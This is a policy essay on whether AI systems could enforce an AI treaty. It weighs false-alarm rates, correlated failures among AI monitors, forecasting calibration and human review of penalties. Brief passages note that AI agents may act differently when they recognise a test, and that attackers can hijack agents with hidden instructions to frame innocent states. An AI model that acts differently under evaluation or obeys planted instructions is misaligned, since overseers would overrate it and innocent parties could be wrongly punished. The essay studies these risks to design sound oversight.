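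Overseers can only plant cases of cheating by methods they know about, though, and the system may treat tests differently from real cases. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that AI agents sometimes adjust their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. If the system is more cautious whenever it recognises a planted case, the tests will overstate how well it does its ordinary work.

### How AI enforcement differs from seismic monitoring

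The IDC's analysts review about 35,000 events a year, and the imagined enforcer would make about 100 times as many judgements. At five minutes per judgement, the pace Erbacher assumed for security analysts, checking them all would take about 170 full-time reviewers. A treaty organisation could afford that many, but five minutes is far too short for a difficult case. Giving each judgement a full working day would take about 16,000 reviewers.

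Operators would also be under pressure to limit the AI system's own computing time. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a full legal analysis of every situation might take too much computation, and suggest that agents could rely on legal intuition to decide when to look more closely. Cutting computation could make some models much less reliable. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its all-correct score on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Other models lost little. GPT-6 Astra's overall score, for example, fell by 2.5 percentage points. Testers would therefore have to measure the enforcer at the reasoning setting it will use in operation.

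An AI enforcer would often have less time to decide as well. An underground test is over before any station records it, so a week of study does not make the violation worse. A forbidden training run may still be under way when it is detected, and once the owner has copied the finished model elsewhere, an inspection cannot undo it. Harack and colleagues note that the verifying side generally wants short delays, while the inspected side may prefer long ones because they protect its secrets. Encrypting each new model until it passes its checks would ease the problem, since nobody could use the model while people examined a doubtful result.

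Seismologists can study records of many past nuclear tests, but an AI treaty would begin with no known violations. Developers would have to train and test the enforcer on invented violations, and would probably make them far more common in the data than in reality. Erbacher criticises the same practice in computer security and cites a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. If 40% of cases were violations, about 98.5% of the hypothetical treaty detector's flags would be correct, compared with 0.1% when one event in 100,000 is a violation.

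People can also deceive an AI system deliberately, whereas earthquakes resemble bombs only by accident. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe attackers who hijack agents with hidden instructions or faked identities. A hostile state might use such methods to make an innocent rival look guilty. The rule of three does not protect against this, because it assumes that future cases resemble the tests, and an attacker would look for cases that do not.

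### When several monitors make the same mistake

Requiring several AI monitors to agree is the obvious protection against a faulty one. If three monitors each have a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm together once in a billion judgements, which is better than the standard of 2.7 in a billion.

But suppose that 1% of each monitor's false alarms come from a weakness that all three share. They will then agree on a false alarm at least once in 100,000 judgements, which is 10,000 times as often as if their false alarms were independent. The enforcer would punish about 37 innocent states a year instead of about one every 270 years.

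Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one extreme case, a group of four questions on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. They got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. In groups where at least three models failed, the question failed most often accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. The models came from three competing companies, so buying monitors from different suppliers would not be enough to make their errors independent.

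Asking the same model again may help even less. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. Nearly all its errors were therefore repeatable, and a vote among several runs would not have corrected them. Weaker models made more random errors, which repetition can correct.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could consult a database of how other agents reasoned in similar situations. Agents would interpret the treaty with less effort and more consistently, but a single wrong interpretation in the database could lead every agent that consulted it to make the same mistake.

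These results are only indirect evidence about treaty monitoring, since the team kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed. Even so, they mean that designers have to demonstrate independence. A human reviewer is also useful as a second check, mainly because people and models make different mistakes. In the study, individuals answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models, but they did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, the reverse of the models.

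### The case for trusting an AI enforcer

An AI system can combine more evidence than a human committee could, and do so for every site every day. To detect half of all violations with a false alarm rate of 2.7 in a billion, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 million. No single sensor provides evidence nearly that strong, but nine independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely to appear if there was a violation as if there wasn't, would have a combined ratio of a billion. Chip locations, electricity use, network traffic and the records of each training run could all contribute. Harack and colleagues recommend combining methods because each is imperfect. Independence is hard to achieve, because one set of forged records could corrupt several of these sources at once.

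The system could also report a probability of guilt instead of a yes or no, which makes the standard look much less demanding. If an enforcer punishes one state a year, each time at a 99% probability of guilt, it will punish one innocent state a century on average. Nobody has to establish a rate of 2.7 in a billion, as long as the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 99% of the states rated 99% likely to be guilty are guilty.

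Forecasting results suggest that AI systems can produce good probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots finished 0.26 points per question behind, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the contest did not show which team was better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, which compared AI models with people who had exceptional forecasting records.

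This is strong evidence that AI systems can weigh messy information about as well as skilled people, but weaker evidence that judgements they give a 99% probability would be right 99% of the time in treaty cases. By the rule of three, testers would need 300 such judgements, all correct, to show that the error rate is below 1%. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs these contests, scored 297 questions in its spring comparison, which would be just about enough if the bots had given 99% on every question and been right every time. Everyone can also eventually check the answers to forecasting questions, which may not be true of treaty accusations, as the dispute over North Korea in 2010 shows. The enforcer might therefore never find out how often it was right.

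*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winning bots of autumn 2025, the feature most strongly linked to better results was a limit on how close a forecast could come to 0% or 100% (a correlation of 0.48). This suggests the bots without a limit were often too confident. An AI enforcer without a limit might therefore reach a 99% threshold for penalties too easily, but one limited to 98% could never reach it.

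Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, much worse than the team of the best ten. More AI judges are not necessarily better, so an organisation that let every member state contribute one would need a way to leave out the poor ones.

The forecasting contests measure average performance, so good forecasts can make up for bad ones. Kelly and colleagues instead measured how often models fail at all. The five best models they tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average probability of getting all 16 answers in a group right was 85.8%. Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason for caution about using these models on satellite images. The wrong answers also often came without any expression of doubt. Doubt appeared in 7% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's models, 14% from Google's and 39% from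 Anthropic's.

Applying those error rates directly to an enforcer would be unfair, because the researchers chose questions that are hard for models. But the risk of a wrongful penalty depends on the worst of millions of judgements, so the reliability results matter more than the forecasting contests for decisions about penalties. The contests do support using AI estimates to rank cases and decide which states to question.

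### Four actions, four thresholds

The table gives a separate, illustrative threshold for each action. It uses the same 3.65 million judgements a year and assumes that one of them concerns a real violation. Under the cost rule, for example, a 99% threshold for penalties implies that a wrongful penalty is 99 times as bad as leaving a violation unpunished.

| Action | Act when the probability exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed | Innocent cases a year, at most | Error-free trials needed to show this | Who decides |
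|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 0.001% | 37 | 100,000 | 110 (16 minutes of operation) | The system |
| Inquiry | 0.1% | 3,700 | 1,000 | 11,000 (about a day) | The system, with people checking a sample |
| Inspection | 10% | 410,000 | 9 | 1.2 million (four months) | People |
| Penalty | 99% | 360 million | 0.01 | 1.1 billion (300 years) | People, after an inspection |

The fourth column follows from the second if the probabilities are calibrated. If every inspected case has at least a 10% chance of being a violation, inspections will average at most nine innocent cases for each guilty one. The counts grow with the number of violations. With 20 violations a year, the 99% threshold would allow one wrongful penalty every five years, and returning to the limit of one a century would require a threshold of 99.95%.

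Logging can be fully automatic, since an entry in a database does an innocent state almost no harm. Inquiries can also be automatic if the treaty makes clear that a question is not an accusation. About three unnecessary questions a day, spread over 10,000 data centres, would be a modest burden. Some governments would still want an official to approve each question, because rivals could leak the questions and present them as evidence of guilt.

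The argument for a human decision is less clear for inspections. Testers could confirm the required false alarm rate in months, and automatic reinspection of a container that has lost contact seems reasonable if both sides agreed to it in advance. But an inspection at a military site or a company's main laboratory can expose secrets, and a council has time to study about ten cases a year.

A penalty should need a human decision, because nobody can show that an automatic system meets the standard. The same is true of a council of governments, and officials also make false accusations, as they did in the Kara Sea case. But people make different errors from the system, and they can ask for evidence that its designers did not think to include. They lose this advantage if they simply approve its recommendations, so the council should see the evidence before it sees the system's probability.

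People who care most about deterrence would object that councils protect allies and avoid trouble with powerful states. If the system and its inspectors correctly identified 80% of violations and the council punished only half of those, 40% of violations would be punished. In the inspection game described earlier, that is low enough to make cheating worthwhile. Another reason to limit the human role is that an inspected state may fear that human assessors will remember or pass on its secrets. Harack and colleagues, who raise this concern, treat human review as a possible next step when automated tests find something wrong.

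An automatic but temporary hold could meet some of these objections. The system might keep a new model encrypted whenever the probability of a violation exceeded 50%, and release the key after a week unless the council voted to extend the hold. With one violation a year, this would affect at most one innocent state a year on average. A week's delay does far less harm than the permanent loss of a model, although a company racing its competitors might disagree. The hold should end by default, because otherwise it would become an indefinite penalty without a vote if the council could not agree.
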